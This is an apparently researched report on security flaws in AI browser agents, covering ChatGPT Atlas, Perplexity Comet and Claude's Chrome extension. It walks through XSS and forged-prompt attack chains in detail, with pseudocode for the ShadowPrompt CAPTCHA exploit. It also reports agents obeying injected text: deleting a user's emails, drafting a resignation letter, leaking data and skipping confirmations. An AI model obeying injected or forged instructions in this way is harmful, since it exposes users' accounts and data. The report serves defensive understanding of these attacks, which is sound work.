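Atlas reported the address to a script that should not have received it. The attacker never read a GitHub page, and the attack did not rely on a flaw in GitHub.

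Hacktron wrote that the technique would also work against Reddit, Facebook and many other services. This is plausible because their sign-in systems also put codes in addresses, but Hacktron demonstrated it only on GitHub. The researchers had not tried to take over a ChatGPT account, which uses a more complicated sign-in process.

### What did not work in Atlas

Several stronger attacks failed. The researchers tried to make Atlas run code on other websites by passing `javascript:` addresses to the tools that open and navigate tabs. They also tried to save a bookmark containing code, but Atlas rejected it, and Atlas had no tool for clicking bookmarks anyway.

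Another function, `handleLink`, came closer. It could open Atlas's internal pages, and it handed some addresses to macOS, which might have started a program. But Atlas opened addresses of local files in a browser tab instead of passing them to macOS, so Hacktron could not launch the calculator the way Ormandy had through WebEx.

After filing the report, the researchers kept trying to repeat their Comet attack in Atlas by starting the agent and telling it to send the victim's emails to their own server. Hacktron said this "didn't work out", but did not explain whether the script failed to start the agent or the agent started and failed to do the task. There is no evidence that Atlas's model ever followed an instruction from the injected script.

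### OpenAI's repair and the fate of Atlas

Hacktron reported the flaw on 23 October 2025, two days after the launch. OpenAI released a fixed version, 1.2025.288.15, the same day and later paid $5,000. The entry for that date in OpenAI's release notes, *ChatGPT Atlas*, mentions Korean and Japanese text input and a confirmation before deleting chat history, but not the security fix.

In June 2026, the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) published *CVE-2026-11326 Detail* (2026), an entry with a description and severity score supplied by OpenAI. According to the entry, the new version limited access to the browser's controls to `*.chatgpt.com`, which removed access for the forum and all other hosts under `openai.com`.

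The remaining entry is still a wildcard. Atlas had to allow `chatgpt.com` because ChatGPT's page needed the controls to work normally, but it is less clear why every subdomain needed them. An XSS flaw on any host under `chatgpt.com` could have given an attacker the same access as Hacktron's script, though the attacker would have had fewer hosts to search for one. Nobody has published such an attack on Atlas.

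Hacktron called the flaw critical, while OpenAI rated it 6.0 out of 10, which counts as medium. OpenAI's description of the flaw mentions browsing history and the opening and closing of tabs, but not sign-in codes. OpenAI rated the loss of confidential data in Atlas as high and the effect on other systems as none. Using a stolen code to break into someone's GitHub account is an effect on another system, so the score appears to leave out the worst part of Hacktron's demonstration. OpenAI also rated the attack as complex, which is fair because the forum requires a login.

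OpenAI has retired Atlas and no longer updates it, according to the company's *ChatGPT Atlas retirement*. An earlier notice, *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work*, said that the browser would stop working on 9 August 2026. It described the change as moving the agent's functions into ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, and did not connect it with the flaw. It also pointed users to a ChatGPT extension for Chrome.

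### SquareX and Comet's command interface

On 19 November 2025, after Hacktron had attacked Comet but before it published the attack, the browser-security company SquareX reported that Comet's built-in extensions could run commands on the user's computer, outside the browser. SiliconANGLE's *SquareX warns hidden API in Perplexity’s Comet browser enables full device takeover* (2025) relayed SquareX's warning that a single XSS flaw would give attackers control of every Comet user's device.

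The claim concerned a Comet function for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI applications to tools and data. Some MCP tools run as programs on the user's own computer, and Comet used the function to start them. SquareX found that one of the built-in extensions could use it to start any program. Comet did not list these extensions in its settings, and users could not switch them off.

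SquareX's demonstration did not use XSS. According to SquareX's *Comet's MCP API Allows AI Browsers to Execute Local Commands*, it had four parts:

1. Comet came with two hidden extensions, one for analytics and one for the agent's actions.
2. The researchers made a malicious extension with the same ID as the analytics extension and installed it in its place. They had to sideload it, that is, install it by hand from a file.
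3. The malicious extension injected a script into a `perplexity.ai` page, and the script sent a command to the agent's extension.
4. The agent's extension used the MCP function to run WannaCry, a well-known piece of ransomware.

Perplexity rejected the report as "fake security research". A spokesperson pointed out that to sideload an extension, a person has to switch on the browser's developer mode and install malware by hand. The company also called the scenario "contrived" and denied that it posed a real security risk, according to SecurityWeek's *SquareX and Perplexity Quarrel Over Alleged Comet Browser Vulnerability*.

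The criticism was right about the demonstration, since someone who can persuade a user to turn on developer mode and install a malicious extension has already achieved a lot. SquareX replied that sideloading was just a convenient way to show what the MCP function could do without breaking into Perplexity, and that a real attacker would more likely use XSS or interfere with the network connection.

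That reply has some merit, because XSS could in principle replace the second part and the first half of the third. The agent's extension treats a script running in a `perplexity.ai` page the same way whether another extension or an XSS flaw put it there. Perplexity also knew that such flaws could occur, because three months earlier Hacktron had shown it one on a `perplexity.ai` subdomain, with a script that sent commands to a built-in extension. Hacktron's report was not yet public when SquareX and Perplexity argued about this in the press.

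But nobody demonstrated the whole attack chain. SquareX did not have an XSS flaw on a Perplexity domain, and it did not show that a page on an arbitrary subdomain could issue the same command as the page in its demonstration. Hacktron did have such an XSS flaw, but it tried to run programs and failed, and it did not mention the MCP function.

Perplexity's other objection, if correct, would also rule out the XSS version of the attack. The company told Help Net Security (*Security gap in Perplexity’s Comet browser exposed users to system-level attacks*) that users set up local MCP programs themselves, specify the command to run, and have to confirm any further commands. SquareX answered that its researchers had set up no MCP program and had seen no request for permission. It said the attack had worked on every Comet installation on macOS and Windows, and that outside researchers had repeated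 it. SquareX's account is more specific on this point, and the demonstration is hard to explain if Comet always asked for confirmation. However, its claim of independent replication came without published results from the outside researchers.

SquareX and Perplexity also disagreed about whether SquareX had reported the problem properly. SquareX said it had notified Perplexity on 4 November and heard nothing. According to TechRadar's *Perplexity responds to Comet browser vulnerability claims, argues "fake news"*, Perplexity said SquareX had sent a link to a Google document that Perplexity could not open, and had not answered its request for access.

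After the report came out, Perplexity disabled the MCP function in an unannounced update. The company confirmed this to Help Net Security and attributed it to an "abundance of caution". The update closed the route SquareX had described, regardless of how an attack began.

### Which of these attacks were prompt injection

Prompt injection, in the strict sense, requires a language model to receive text from an attacker and follow it as an instruction. Of the XSS attacks described here, only Hacktron's written task in Comet meets this definition, and the changed username is the evidence that it worked. The direct tool calls in Comet began with the same flaw on the logout page but bypassed the model. The theft of sign-in codes in Atlas also bypassed the model. SquareX's demonstration also worked by sending a command to an extension, and it did not begin with XSS.

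OpenAI's classification of the Atlas flaw fits this reading. The company filed it under improper access control, a category for programs that let someone use functions they have no right to. OpenAI's (2025) policy on vulnerability records excludes problems with a model's behaviour, such as jailbreaks.

The difference affects which repairs would have helped. Better training against malicious instructions could not have protected Atlas users' GitHub accounts, because the theft did not involve the model. In Comet, removing the direct tool calls would have blocked Hacktron's published method of reading Gmail, but an attacker could still have asked the agent in plain words to open the mailbox and read the latest message.

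## December 2025: from a CAPTCHA subdomain to Claude's Chrome extension

Oren Yomtov of Koi Security reported the ShadowPrompt attack to Anthropic on 26 December 2025. The attack let a website give Claude's Chrome extension an instruction as soon as a user opened the site. It worked because the extension accepted prompts from every subdomain of `claude.ai`, and one of those subdomains still served an old CAPTCHA page with an XSS flaw.

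Almost all the public evidence comes from Koi Security, which sells software for monitoring browser extensions and so benefits when companies worry about them. The Hacker News based its account on Koi's report. But Koi published excerpts of the vulnerable code, and it says Anthropic confirmed the problem within a day.

### A message for the onboarding demo

Yomtov started with the messages that the extension accepted from web pages. One type, `onboarding_task`, had a field called `prompt`, and the extension passed any text in that field straight to Claude. According to Koi Security, Anthropic had designed this message type for the demo that introduces new users to the extension. Presumably the demo's web page sent a sample request, and Claude carried it out in the user's browser.

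Such a demo normally needs only a few sample requests, which the developer can write in advance. If this one did, the page could have sent only a request's number, and the extension could have looked up the text. An attacker could then have started the demo at an awkward moment, but could not have given Claude a new instruction.

The extension accepted this message from any page under `*.claude.ai`. Koi did not publish the manifest, but it must have covered the subdomains, because Chrome would not otherwise have delivered their messages. The extension's listener could still have rejected those messages, but according to Koi it did not distinguish between the subdomains. Anthropic later restricted the message to `https://claude.ai`, which suggests the demo never needed the other hosts.

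Yomtov now had to find a subdomain of `claude.ai` where he could run JavaScript, much as Hacktron had looked for a flaw anywhere under `perplexity.ai`.

### Another company's code on Anthropic's subdomain

He found a candidate in `a-cdn.claude.ai`. Anthropic used this host for CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep out bots, and Arkose Labs supplied the code on it.

According to Arkose Labs' *Client-Side Instructions*, a website's page loads a script from Arkose that collects data about the visitor and shows a puzzle if Arkose requires one. The script then gives the page a one-time token, and the website's server verifies the token with Arkose.

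The script normally comes from one of Arkose's own addresses. Arkose Labs' *Domain Policy* lists `cdn.arkoselabs.com` and a host that includes the customer's name, but adds that some customers receive custom addresses. Arkose offers a "vanity URL", a subdomain of the customer's own domain, such as `arkose.yourdomain.com`.

Arkose gives speed as the reason. According to Arkose Labs' *Latency Best Practices*, browsers prioritize scripts from the website's own domain, which helps most on slow networks and older devices. Visitors may have to wait for the script before logging in, so even a short delay can annoy them. Arkose reports that customers have cut the delay by as much as half by combining its recommendations, but it gives no figure for the vanity URL alone.

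*Custom subdomain setup*, a guide from Fingerprint, which recognises returning visitors for its customers, lists three more advantages: most ad blockers allow requests to a website's own subdomain, browsers treat the vendor's cookies as the website's own and block them less often, and fraudsters have more trouble noticing the service. All three would help a company that detects bots. Anthropic may have had any of these reasons, or it may simply have followed Arkose's advice on speed.

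The browser assigns rights to code by the host that serves it, regardless of which company wrote it. Websites often put a vendor on a subdomain with a CNAME record, a DNS entry that makes one name an alias for another. *CNAME Cloaking and Bounce Tracking Defense*, by the developers of WebKit, Safari's browser engine, explains that web pages cannot see this substitution, so the vendor gets the same powers as the website's owner. It cites a study that found 1,762 websites doing this for trackers alone. Koi did not say whether `a-cdn.claude.ai` was such an alias, but Arkose's code would have had the same origin however it was delivered from that host.

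On most websites the risk is limited, because code on the vendor's subdomain cannot read the main site's pages. But the extension's wildcard let code on `a-cdn.claude.ai` send prompts to Claude. Arkose's own scripts could have sent one without any XSS flaw, and so could an attacker who had broken into the server that supplied them. If the CAPTCHA had stayed on `cdn.arkoselabs.com`, the same XSS flaw would have let Yomtov run code on an origin that the extension did not accept.

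Arkose Labs does not mention this risk in its guides. It advises customers to weigh the security benefits of two other options against the time they take, but gives no such advice about vanity URLs. One is to put the CAPTCHA in an iframe, which keeps its scripts from changing the customer's page. The other is an integrity check, which confirms that nobody has altered a script. Neither would have stopped Yomtov, because he attacked the CAPTCHA page itself and used an unaltered release of Arkose's code.

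Arkose Labs' *Iframe Setup Guide* comes closer. It tells customers who host the CAPTCHA's iframe themselves to set up a "separate domain" for it, but its example, `iframe.arkoselabs.com`, is a subdomain. A customer who copied the example would get a separate origin, but a wildcard for the main domain would still cover it.

Arkose had no part in the browser extension, so it could hardly have warned its customers about it. At Anthropic, the people who chose the CAPTCHA's address may never have spoken to the people who wrote the extension's allowlist, and neither decision looks dangerous to someone who doesn't know about the other.

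### An old release at a guessable address

Arkose offers several types of puzzle, and Yomtov looked through the components behind them. Most were well made. Then he noticed this path in one of the addresses:

```
/fc/assets/ec-game-core/game-core/1.26.0/standard/index.html
```

The number 1.26.0 is the component's version. Yomtov tried lower numbers one after another to see whether the server still had earlier releases. Koi Security reports that an older version was still online and had a flaw that 1.26.0 did not have, but the firm did not publish that version's number.

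This kind of search takes little effort, because version numbers follow a pattern and a program can try hundreds of them in a short time. The server sends the whole component to anyone who asks for it, so an attacker who finds a release can study its code for as long as they like.

Software companies often keep old releases online so that pages that still refer to them keep working. Koi did not say why Arkose had kept this one. An attacker could use it even if no page on `claude.ai` had done so for years, because the attacker's page chooses which address to load in its iframe. If no Anthropic page linked to the old release, a security scan that only follows links from those pages could have missed it.

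An origin does not include the path, so the old and current releases shared the origin `https://a-cdn.claude.ai`, and the extension could not use it to tell them apart. Arkose had already written a version without the flaw, but the subdomain remained vulnerable as long as the old one stayed online. Guardio had used a forgotten page in the same way against Opera's My Flow, although that attack also required a malicious extension.

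### Interface text that could contain code

The old component contained a DOM-based XSS flaw, which resulted from two mistakes. The first was in the way it received data. The component ran in an iframe and got information from the surrounding page through `postMessage`. Its listener worked roughly like this:

```
when a message arrives:
    if its name is "assign_session_data":
        copy its stringTable into the component's data
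```

The `stringTable` field held the text the puzzle displayed. Arkose may have supplied this text separately so that the same puzzle could appear in many languages. The listener never checked `event.origin`, so any page that loaded the component in an iframe could replace the text with its own.

In Arkose Labs' published sample code, the customer's page also acts on messages without checking that they came from the CAPTCHA, and the CAPTCHA sends its messages to whatever page embeds it. These samples are not the vulnerable component, and their listeners mostly show, hide or resize the iframe, so a forged message could do little harm. But a developer who used them as a model would learn to leave the check out.

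A vendor also has a harder time writing this check than the owner of one website does. The same component runs on many customers' pages, so its developers cannot hard-code a single permitted origin. They need a separate list for each customer, and the component has to get that list from somewhere an attacker cannot change it. This may explain why the check was missing, but a component on `a-cdn.claude.ai` needed to accept messages from very few sites.

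The second mistake was in how the component displayed the text. Its developers used React, a JavaScript library for building web interfaces. React normally shows a string as plain characters, so any HTML tags in it have no effect. To make the browser interpret the tags, a developer has to use a property named, as a warning, `dangerouslySetInnerHTML`. The component used this property for the puzzle's text without first removing anything harmful. Perhaps the developers wanted to put bold type or links in the instructions.

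The listener accepted text from anyone, so an attacker could include a broken image that carried JavaScript, and the browser ran the script as code from `a-cdn.claude.ai`. Displaying the text as HTML would have been reasonably safe if it had come only from Arkose.

Fixing either mistake in the component would have prevented the XSS. An origin check would have blocked the text sent by the attacker's page. If the component had displayed that text as plain text instead of HTML, the attacker could have changed the wording of the puzzle, and perhaps misled a visitor, but could not have run code.

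A firewall on the server would not have helped much, because the messages between the attacker's page and the iframe stayed inside the victim's browser. The firewall could have inspected only an ordinary request for an old CAPTCHA page. In the Comet attack, by contrast, the hostile code was part of the address that the browser sent to Perplexity.

### One visit to a hostile page

Suppose that a user has a vulnerable version of the Claude extension and opens `https://example.org`, which belongs to an attacker. In outline, the attacker's code does this:

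```
on https://example.org:
    load the old CAPTCHA page in an invisible iframe
    send it a stringTable that contains SCRIPT

SCRIPT, running as https://a-cdn.claude.ai:
    send the Claude extension an onboarding_task with PROMPT
```

The visit then proceeds as follows:

1. The attacker's page loads the old component from `a-cdn.claude.ai` in an iframe that the user cannot see. A server can tell browsers which websites may embed its pages, but this server evidently had no rule that kept out `example.org`.
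2. The attacker's page sends the component a message with new text for the puzzle. The browser correctly reports the sender's origin as `https://example.org`. The component does not check it and accepts the text.
3. The component inserts the text into its page as HTML, the image fails to load, and the browser runs the attacker's script. No other page sends anything at this point, so there is no origin to check. The component should have removed the script or displayed the text as plain characters.
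4. The script sends the extension an `onboarding_task` message with the attacker's prompt. Chrome compares the iframe's address with the manifest, finds that the wildcard covers it, and delivers the message. The extension sees the origin `https://a-cdn.claude.ai`. It does not check whether that host has any reason to start the onboarding demo, or whether the message came from an iframe.
5. The extension gives the prompt to Claude as a request from the user. The message format that Koi published has no field for the sender's address, so Claude probably received nothing to connect the prompt with either website. The extension does not ask the user to confirm it.

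In the second step, the component has the information it needs to reject the message but doesn't use it. By the fourth step, that information is no longer available, because the extension receives only the origin of the injected script.

A CAPTCHA iframe can be invisible for legitimate reasons. In the sample code that Arkose Labs provides for pop-up puzzles, the iframe has no width or height until the service shows a puzzle. A browser that blocked every hidden CAPTCHA iframe would therefore block legitimate ones.

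The victim could not see the iframe but could see the prompt in Claude's sidebar, although Koi Security wrote that "the victim sees nothing". In Koi's demonstration, Claude also worked in the tab the user was looking at. Koi said it had used the visible tab only for the demonstration, and that a malicious site could also create background tabs and control them. It also said the site could open the sidebar if it was closed, which might itself attract attention. An alert user might notice a request they had not made, but Claude could already have begun to act on it.

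### Why the user did not have to click

Browsers block some actions until the user clicks or presses a key, as they usually do with pop-up windows, but no step in this attack needed either. A page can load an iframe and send it a message as soon as the page opens. The component then displayed the new text without waiting for the user to start the puzzle, and an image that failed to load triggered the script. A script on an accepted page can also call `chrome.runtime.sendMessage` without a click.

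The extension could have shown the prompt and waited for the user's approval before acting on it. Yomtov told The Hacker News that the attack involved "no permission prompts".

The victim still had to open a page the attacker controlled. An attacker might have sent out links, bought advertising or hacked a website people already visited. But the victim did not have to solve a CAPTCHA or have an account on the vulnerable subdomain. This made the XSS flaw easier to use than the one in Atlas, where the attacker first had to log the victim's browser in to OpenAI's forum. The victim presumably had to be signed in to Claude, because otherwise the extension could not have used the model.

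### Why the same-origin policy did not stop the attack

The same-origin policy worked as intended throughout the attack. It prevented the page on `example.org` from reading the CAPTCHA page in its iframe and the injected script from reading `claude.ai` or the user's mailbox, but the attacker didn't need to do either.

The same-origin policy allows a page to embed an iframe from another origin and send it a message, as the attacker's page did. The component then inserted the attacker's text into its own page, so that step stayed within one origin. The injected script contacted the extension through Chrome's messaging functions, which the policy does not govern.

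From there, Claude could use the extension's permission to work on other websites, so the attacker's script never needed access to them.

### Why neither flaw was enough

An ordinary website's address does not match the wildcard `*.claude.ai`, so without the XSS flaw the attacker would have needed another way to run code on a subdomain, such as taking over one that Anthropic had abandoned or breaking into a vendor's server. Yomtov needed only one vulnerable page among those that Anthropic and its vendors had placed under `claude.ai`.

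If the extension had accepted prompts only from `https://claude.ai`, the injected script could not have sent Claude a prompt. It could still have altered the CAPTCHA puzzle, and it might have interfered with cookies that `claude.ai` shared with its subdomains, although Koi reported no such attack. Someone who found the XSS flaw without knowing about the extension might reasonably have rated it as minor.

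A company that tests its websites and its extension separately can therefore underestimate both problems. Someone testing only the extension would find a wildcard that allows only the company's own domain, and someone testing only the CAPTCHA would find XSS on an unimportant host. Yomtov avoided this by starting with the extension's allowlist and then searching the subdomains it covered.

### How the attack compares with the one on Comet

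Hacktron had published its attack on Comet a month before Yomtov reported his. In both cases, the maker's extension accepted commands from every subdomain of the maker's domain, and an XSS flaw on a minor page let an attacker send them. The Comet attack required the victim to open a link to the vulnerable page, but the Claude attack loaded its vulnerable page invisibly on any website the attacker chose.

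In Comet, the injected script could also call the browser's tools directly and read pages without the language model. Koi Security described no such direct access in the Claude extension. The attack it described sent Claude a prompt, so the attacker depended on Claude to carry out the request.

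## What an assistant does with an instruction it takes for the user's

With a forged user message, the attacker makes the request directly instead of using text hidden in a page to divert the assistant from the user's request. In the ShadowPrompt attack, the result depended on whether Claude would carry out the request and whether the extension asked the user first.

### What Koi showed and what it claimed

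Koi Security published a video in which a malicious website uses the attack to steal a Google account. According to the firm, the attacker gets a lasting access token for the victim's Gmail, Drive and contacts. A program gives Google such a token instead of a password, so the attacker could use it from another computer.

Koi also wrote that an attacker could read the victim's Google Drive, export their chat history with AI models and send emails in their name. The video is evidence only for the theft of the token, but the token might be enough for some of these actions. If it covers Drive, the attacker can read the files there without further help from Claude. To send emails, the attacker would need either a token that allows it or Claude's help in Gmail, and Koi does not specify whether the token allows it. The chat history has nothing to do with a Google token, so Claude would have had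 to open it and pass it on. That is plausible for an assistant that can read the user's logged-in pages, but Koi published no demonstration of it.

The attacker controlled the prompt, but Claude still had to choose the steps and agree to take them, so Koi's broadest claim, that the attacker "completely controls your browser", is overstated. Koi's video shows that the theft was possible, but Koi didn't publish the prompt used in it or the number of attempts needed, so readers can't tell how reliably the attack worked.

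There is no public report of criminals using the attack. The Hacker News wrote only that the flaw "could have been exploited". SOCRadar, a security company, said that public reporting had not confirmed any attacks on users or any group behind them, but that this does not prove nothing happened. Such an attack might also be hard to trace. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) points out that an agent works inside the user's own session, so its actions look the same as the user's in the logs.

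Koi's figure of more than three million users comes from a report it wrote after the repairs, and the extension may have had fewer when Yomtov found the flaw. According to Anthropic's *Piloting Claude in Chrome*, the extension started with 1,000 testers in August 2025. Anthropic opened it to the Pro, Team and Enterprise plans on 18 December, eight days before Yomtov reported the flaw.

### The approval that did not appear

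When the pilot began, Anthropic called permissions the first line of defence against prompt injection. Users could grant or revoke Claude's access to individual websites, and Claude asked them before taking high-risk actions such as publishing, buying something or sharing personal data. In an experimental "autonomous mode", Claude asked less often, but some safeguards remained for the most sensitive actions. Anthropic also blocked Claude from certain kinds of website, including financial services.

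By the spring of 2026, users could choose between two modes, "Ask before acting" and "Act without asking". In the first, according to an Anthropic help page from March 2026, Claude drew up a plan and carried it all out once the user approved it. It asked again only before certain high-risk actions or when it needed to do something outside the plan. According to Flowhat (2026), a technology blog summarising Anthropic's guide, the second mode gave Claude near-complete autonomy, though some actions still required approval. The settings in December 2025 were probably similar, but these descriptions were written a few months after the attack.

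In "Ask before acting" mode, a forged prompt should have produced a plan. A later version of Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* explains that the plan lists the websites Claude would use and how it would proceed. A user who had asked for nothing would have seen a proposal to work in their Google account and could have rejected it.

Koi says no permission prompt appeared but does not explain why or name the mode it used. The test browser may have been set to "Act without asking", in which case users in the other mode may have been safer than the report suggests. The tester may instead have already given Claude standing permission for the websites involved. Or tasks from the onboarding demo may have skipped approval, since permission prompts would interrupt the introduction. That would be the worst case, because the user's choice of mode would not have mattered.

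Koi does not describe how it stole the token. Programs usually get access to a Google account through a consent page, where the account's owner clicks a button to allow it. In the later guide, Anthropic requires the user's explicit permission for "granting authorizations" in every mode. If Claude clicked the consent button in Koi's video, this rule should have stopped it, assuming the rule already applied in December. But the guide is not entirely clear, because it also says that Claude "doesn't pause to ask" in the mode with the fewest checks.

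### How training ranks instructions by their source

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes one way of training an agent to follow the user and not the page:

1. A language model in the role of the attacker writes an instruction to hide in a page or an email.
2. A simulator runs the browser agent on that content and returns a record of the agent's reasoning and actions.
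3. The attacking model uses the record to improve the instruction, and repeats this several times. Reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, makes it better at finding attacks that work.
4. OpenAI trains a new version of the agent against the successful attacks, so that it learns to ignore them and keep to what the user wants.

In OpenAI's example, the attacker sends the user an email with a hidden instruction to write a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. The user later asks the agent for an out-of-office reply. The agent finds the email, follows the instruction and resigns on the user's behalf.

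The agent should clearly have written the out-of-office reply, because the user asked for it, while the instruction to write a letter of resignation came from an email. The agent learns to notice this kind of conflict, but a forged user message doesn't create one. If the instruction to write the letter had appeared to come from the user, an agent trained to follow the user's wishes would have had a reason to write it.

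The ranking also depends on labels that the software attaches to each piece of text. *Site Isolation is Dead* (Lee, Keum and colleagues, 2026) describes how BrowserOS, an open-source browser with a built-in agent, places a page's content between two tags that mark it as untrusted. The researchers added a closing tag to the text of their own page, so that their instruction appeared to be outside the marked area. The ShadowPrompt attacker did not need to do this.

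Brave's security researchers think many attacks on AI browsers have a common cause, which is failing to separate the user's input from web content. In *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*, Chaikin and Sahib hid faint blue text on a yellow background in a web page. When a user took a screenshot and asked Comet about it, Comet extracted the hidden text and passed it to the model without separating it from the user's question. In Claude's extension, the mistake came earlier, when the listener accepted the attacker's prompt as a user request.

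Correct labels do not solve the whole problem. The 2026 paper *WAAA! Web Adversaries Against Agentic Browsers* argues that earlier work on AI browsers focused on indirect prompt injection and neglected the tricks that websites have long played on people. It lists 20 attacks, some from the web and some specific to language models, and implements 18 of them. Ten familiar web threats reappeared, often in a stronger form. The researchers repeated 14 of the attacks on four major models from several vendors, and they worked there too.

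*WAAA!* describes the agent as a confused deputy that cannot distinguish the steps of its task from an attack. An agent that correctly identifies which text comes from the page can still fall for a trap, because most tasks require it to act on the page's content. For example, a user who asks the agent to register for an event wants it to follow the instructions on the registration form. An attacker who plants a trap in the page still has to make it look like part of the user's task, while an attacker who can forge a user message chooses the task.

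### What the safeguards around the model inspect

Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* describes two automatic safeguards that the company later added to supplement the model's training. "Probes" scan the results of Claude's actions, such as the text of a page it has opened, for signs of a hidden instruction. If a probe finds one, Claude receives a warning to treat the content with suspicion and, if necessary, to check with the user. Anthropic first used probes with Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. The newer safeguard is a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories. It examines each action just before Claude takes it and blocks any action that does not match what the user "originally asked for".

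If the probes examine only the results of actions, which is all Anthropic describes, they would have missed the prompt in the ShadowPrompt attack even if they were running at the time, because it arrived through the extension's message interface. The classifier would have checked Claude's actions, but against the attacker's request, and opening the victim's Google account fits a request to steal from it.

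The classifier might still have stopped the theft because, according to the permissions guide, it also checks whether an action is safe, for example whether it would send private data to an outsider. That check can work no matter who made the request. But it is harder to apply without a genuine request to compare the action with, because users sometimes want to send private data to other people.

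Lee and colleagues built a similar safeguard for BrowserOS and for Nanobrowser, an open-source extension. A second language model compared each proposed action with the user's prompt, the current plan and the earlier actions. In BrowserOS, the researchers also stopped passing page content to the part of the agent that makes the plan. With these changes, the success rate of hidden instructions fell from 89% to zero in tests on BrowserOS and from 52% to zero on Nanobrowser. BrowserOS completed 14% of ordinary tasks, down from 20%, while Nanobrowser did about as well as before. But the safeguard treats the user's prompt as trustworthy, and the researchers recommend checking separately where that prompt came from.

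### How often hidden instructions succeed

Anthropic published its first results for the extension in August 2025, from a test of 123 cases based on 29 attack scenarios, with Claude in autonomous mode. In one case, an email imitating an employer contained a request to delete messages as "mailbox hygiene", and Claude deleted the user's emails without asking. A smaller set covered four types of browser-specific attack, including invisible form fields and instructions in tab titles.

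Newer Claude models resisted every attack in an evaluation from the pilot, even without probes or the classifier. Anthropic therefore replaced that evaluation with a harder one, using attacks supplied by professional red-teamers, who test systems by attacking them. The published rates for the harder evaluation exclude attacks in which Claude never came across the malicious text.

| Test | Model and safeguards | Attacks that succeeded |
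|---|---|---|
| August 2025, 123 cases | Extension without the new safeguards | 23.6% |
| August 2025, 123 cases | Extension with the new safeguards | 11.2% |
| August 2025, four browser-specific types | Extension without the new safeguards | 35.7% |
| August 2025, four browser-specific types | Extension with the new safeguards | 0% |
| Harder test, 2026 | Opus 4.5, no added safeguards | 17.6% |
| Harder test, 2026 | Opus 4.5 with probes from November 2025 | 16.7% |
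| Harder test, 2026 | Opus 5, no added safeguards | 3.8% |
| Harder test, 2026 | Opus 5 with probes and classifier | 0% |
| Harder test, 2026 | Fable 5 with probes and classifier | 0.3% |

The results from 2025 and 2026 are not comparable because the attacks were different. But in the harder test, the newer model did much better than the older one without added safeguards. The November 2025 probes made little difference to Opus 4.5. Anthropic says the few successful attacks on Fable 5 all involved low-severity scenarios.

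These are a developer's tests of its own product, and its announcement does not give the number of attacks in the harder test. A rate of zero also covers only the attacks the testers tried. Researchers presented a group of attacks called PleaseFix at the Black Hat security conference in 2026. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, a single request to summarise an inbox led Claude in Chrome to leak the user's Gmail, share their Google Drive and give up control of several accounts, including Slack.

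### Why these rates say little about forged messages

Anthropic's tests placed the attacker's text in content that Claude encountered while working for a user. The low rates show that Claude usually ignores instructions in such content, but the tests did not measure how it responds to an instruction that the extension presents as the user's own. A model that always obeyed the user and never obeyed a page would score a perfect 0% on such a test and still carry out every forged request.

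This is an inference from the design of the tests, since neither of Anthropic's two announcements reports a test with forged user messages. Researchers had reasons to leave such messages out. *Mind the Web* (2025), a study of attacks on web agents, excluded direct instructions because the attacker would need access to the agent, which it called "unrealistic in most scenarios". That view was reasonable in June 2025, but two months later Hacktron used a flawed logout page to get this access to Comet.

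Lee and colleagues tried both channels on the same software, but not on Claude. They examined two open-source browsers and seven extensions, and forged user prompts in eight of the nine. The exception, WebPilot, could only read and summarise pages. In Nanobrowser, the forged message had the type `new_task` and a field containing the attacker's text, much like the `onboarding_task` message in Claude's extension.

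XSS alone was not enough for the attack, because these products accepted messages from their own scripts but not from web pages. The researchers used known memory flaws in an old version of Chromium to take over the process that displayed their page, then sent messages that appeared to come from the product's own script. BrowserOS later began to take prompts through a small server on the user's computer. The researchers found that an ordinary web page could send forged requests to that server without exploiting a memory flaw.

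The page text in their comparison asked for a single action, opening an address, and it worked at the rates of 89% and 52% given above. When the researchers hid instructions for several steps in a page, the attacks failed. Forged prompts completed tasks of that kind:

- In BrowserOS, the agent opened a conference's submission site, downloaded the victim's unpublished paper and summarised the abstract. It then opened the attacker's website with the summary in the address, which delivered the text to the attacker.
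- In Nanobrowser, the agent wrote a phishing email based on the victim's earlier conversations, which the attack had also stolen, and sent it from the victim's Gmail account.

This is the best available evidence that a forged user message gives an attacker more than hidden text does. However, the researchers demonstrated only selected tasks, did not report how often forged prompts succeeded, and used fairly simple hidden instructions. OpenAI reports that its trained attacker found hidden instructions that led an agent through tens or even hundreds of steps, so hidden text can also make an agent carry out long tasks. Still, on the two products that Lee and colleagues compared, forging the user's prompt got the attacker further with less persuasion.

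The University of Washington's *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* reports tests of seven AI browsers and assistants, including Claude's extension, in early 2026. It warns that when an agent reads a page containing a frame from another site, the same-origin policy may be only as strong as the agent's defences against prompt injection. An attacker who can forge a user message may avoid many of those defences.

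### Refusals and requests for confirmation

Anthropic lists actions that Claude must not take even if the real user wants them, including purchases, creating accounts and permanently deleting emails, so Claude should refuse a forged request to empty someone's mailbox. The list also forbids "completing instructions from emails or web content", but that entry would not help here, because Claude can apply it only if it knows that the instruction came from a web page.

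An attacker may be able to avoid a refusal by asking for something ordinary, such as sharing a document with a colleague. Claude cannot tell from those words that the "colleague" is a thief.

Existing refusal tests do not establish how Claude would respond. *Harness Matters* (2026) divides research on attacks against web agents by whether the attacker is a malicious user or an untrusted website. The tests with malicious users cover requests for things like cybercrime, harassment or misinformation, which a model can recognise as harmful from the text. A forged request to share a document fits neither group, because it reaches the model as the user's request but the user is the victim.

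Assistants do not always refuse even openly harmful requests. Chiang, Lee and colleagues found that web agents carried out malicious tasks, such as phishing, at high rates, even though the underlying models refused them outside the agent. They attribute the difference partly to agents embedding the request in their instructions and working through it in several steps. Newer models may do better, but a model's refusal in an ordinary chat is weak evidence that it would refuse as a browser agent.

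Asking for confirmation is more promising, because the question goes to the real user. An attacker who forges a request still cannot click "Approve" on the victim's screen, provided the extension prevents web pages and the agent from reaching that button. The user then has to read the question and notice that they never requested the action, which should be easier than spotting one wrong step in a task they did request.

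Confirmation only helps if the assistant asks for it. According to *A Survey on Agentic Security*, whether it asks often depends on the model's estimate of the risk, not on a fixed rule. Zenity Labs' *Grand Theft Atlas* found that hidden text could make Atlas skip a confirmation, while a limit written into Atlas's code kept it from clicking the final purchase button. Some ways of sending data out may also look harmless. In the attack on BrowserOS, for example, the last step was opening a web page.

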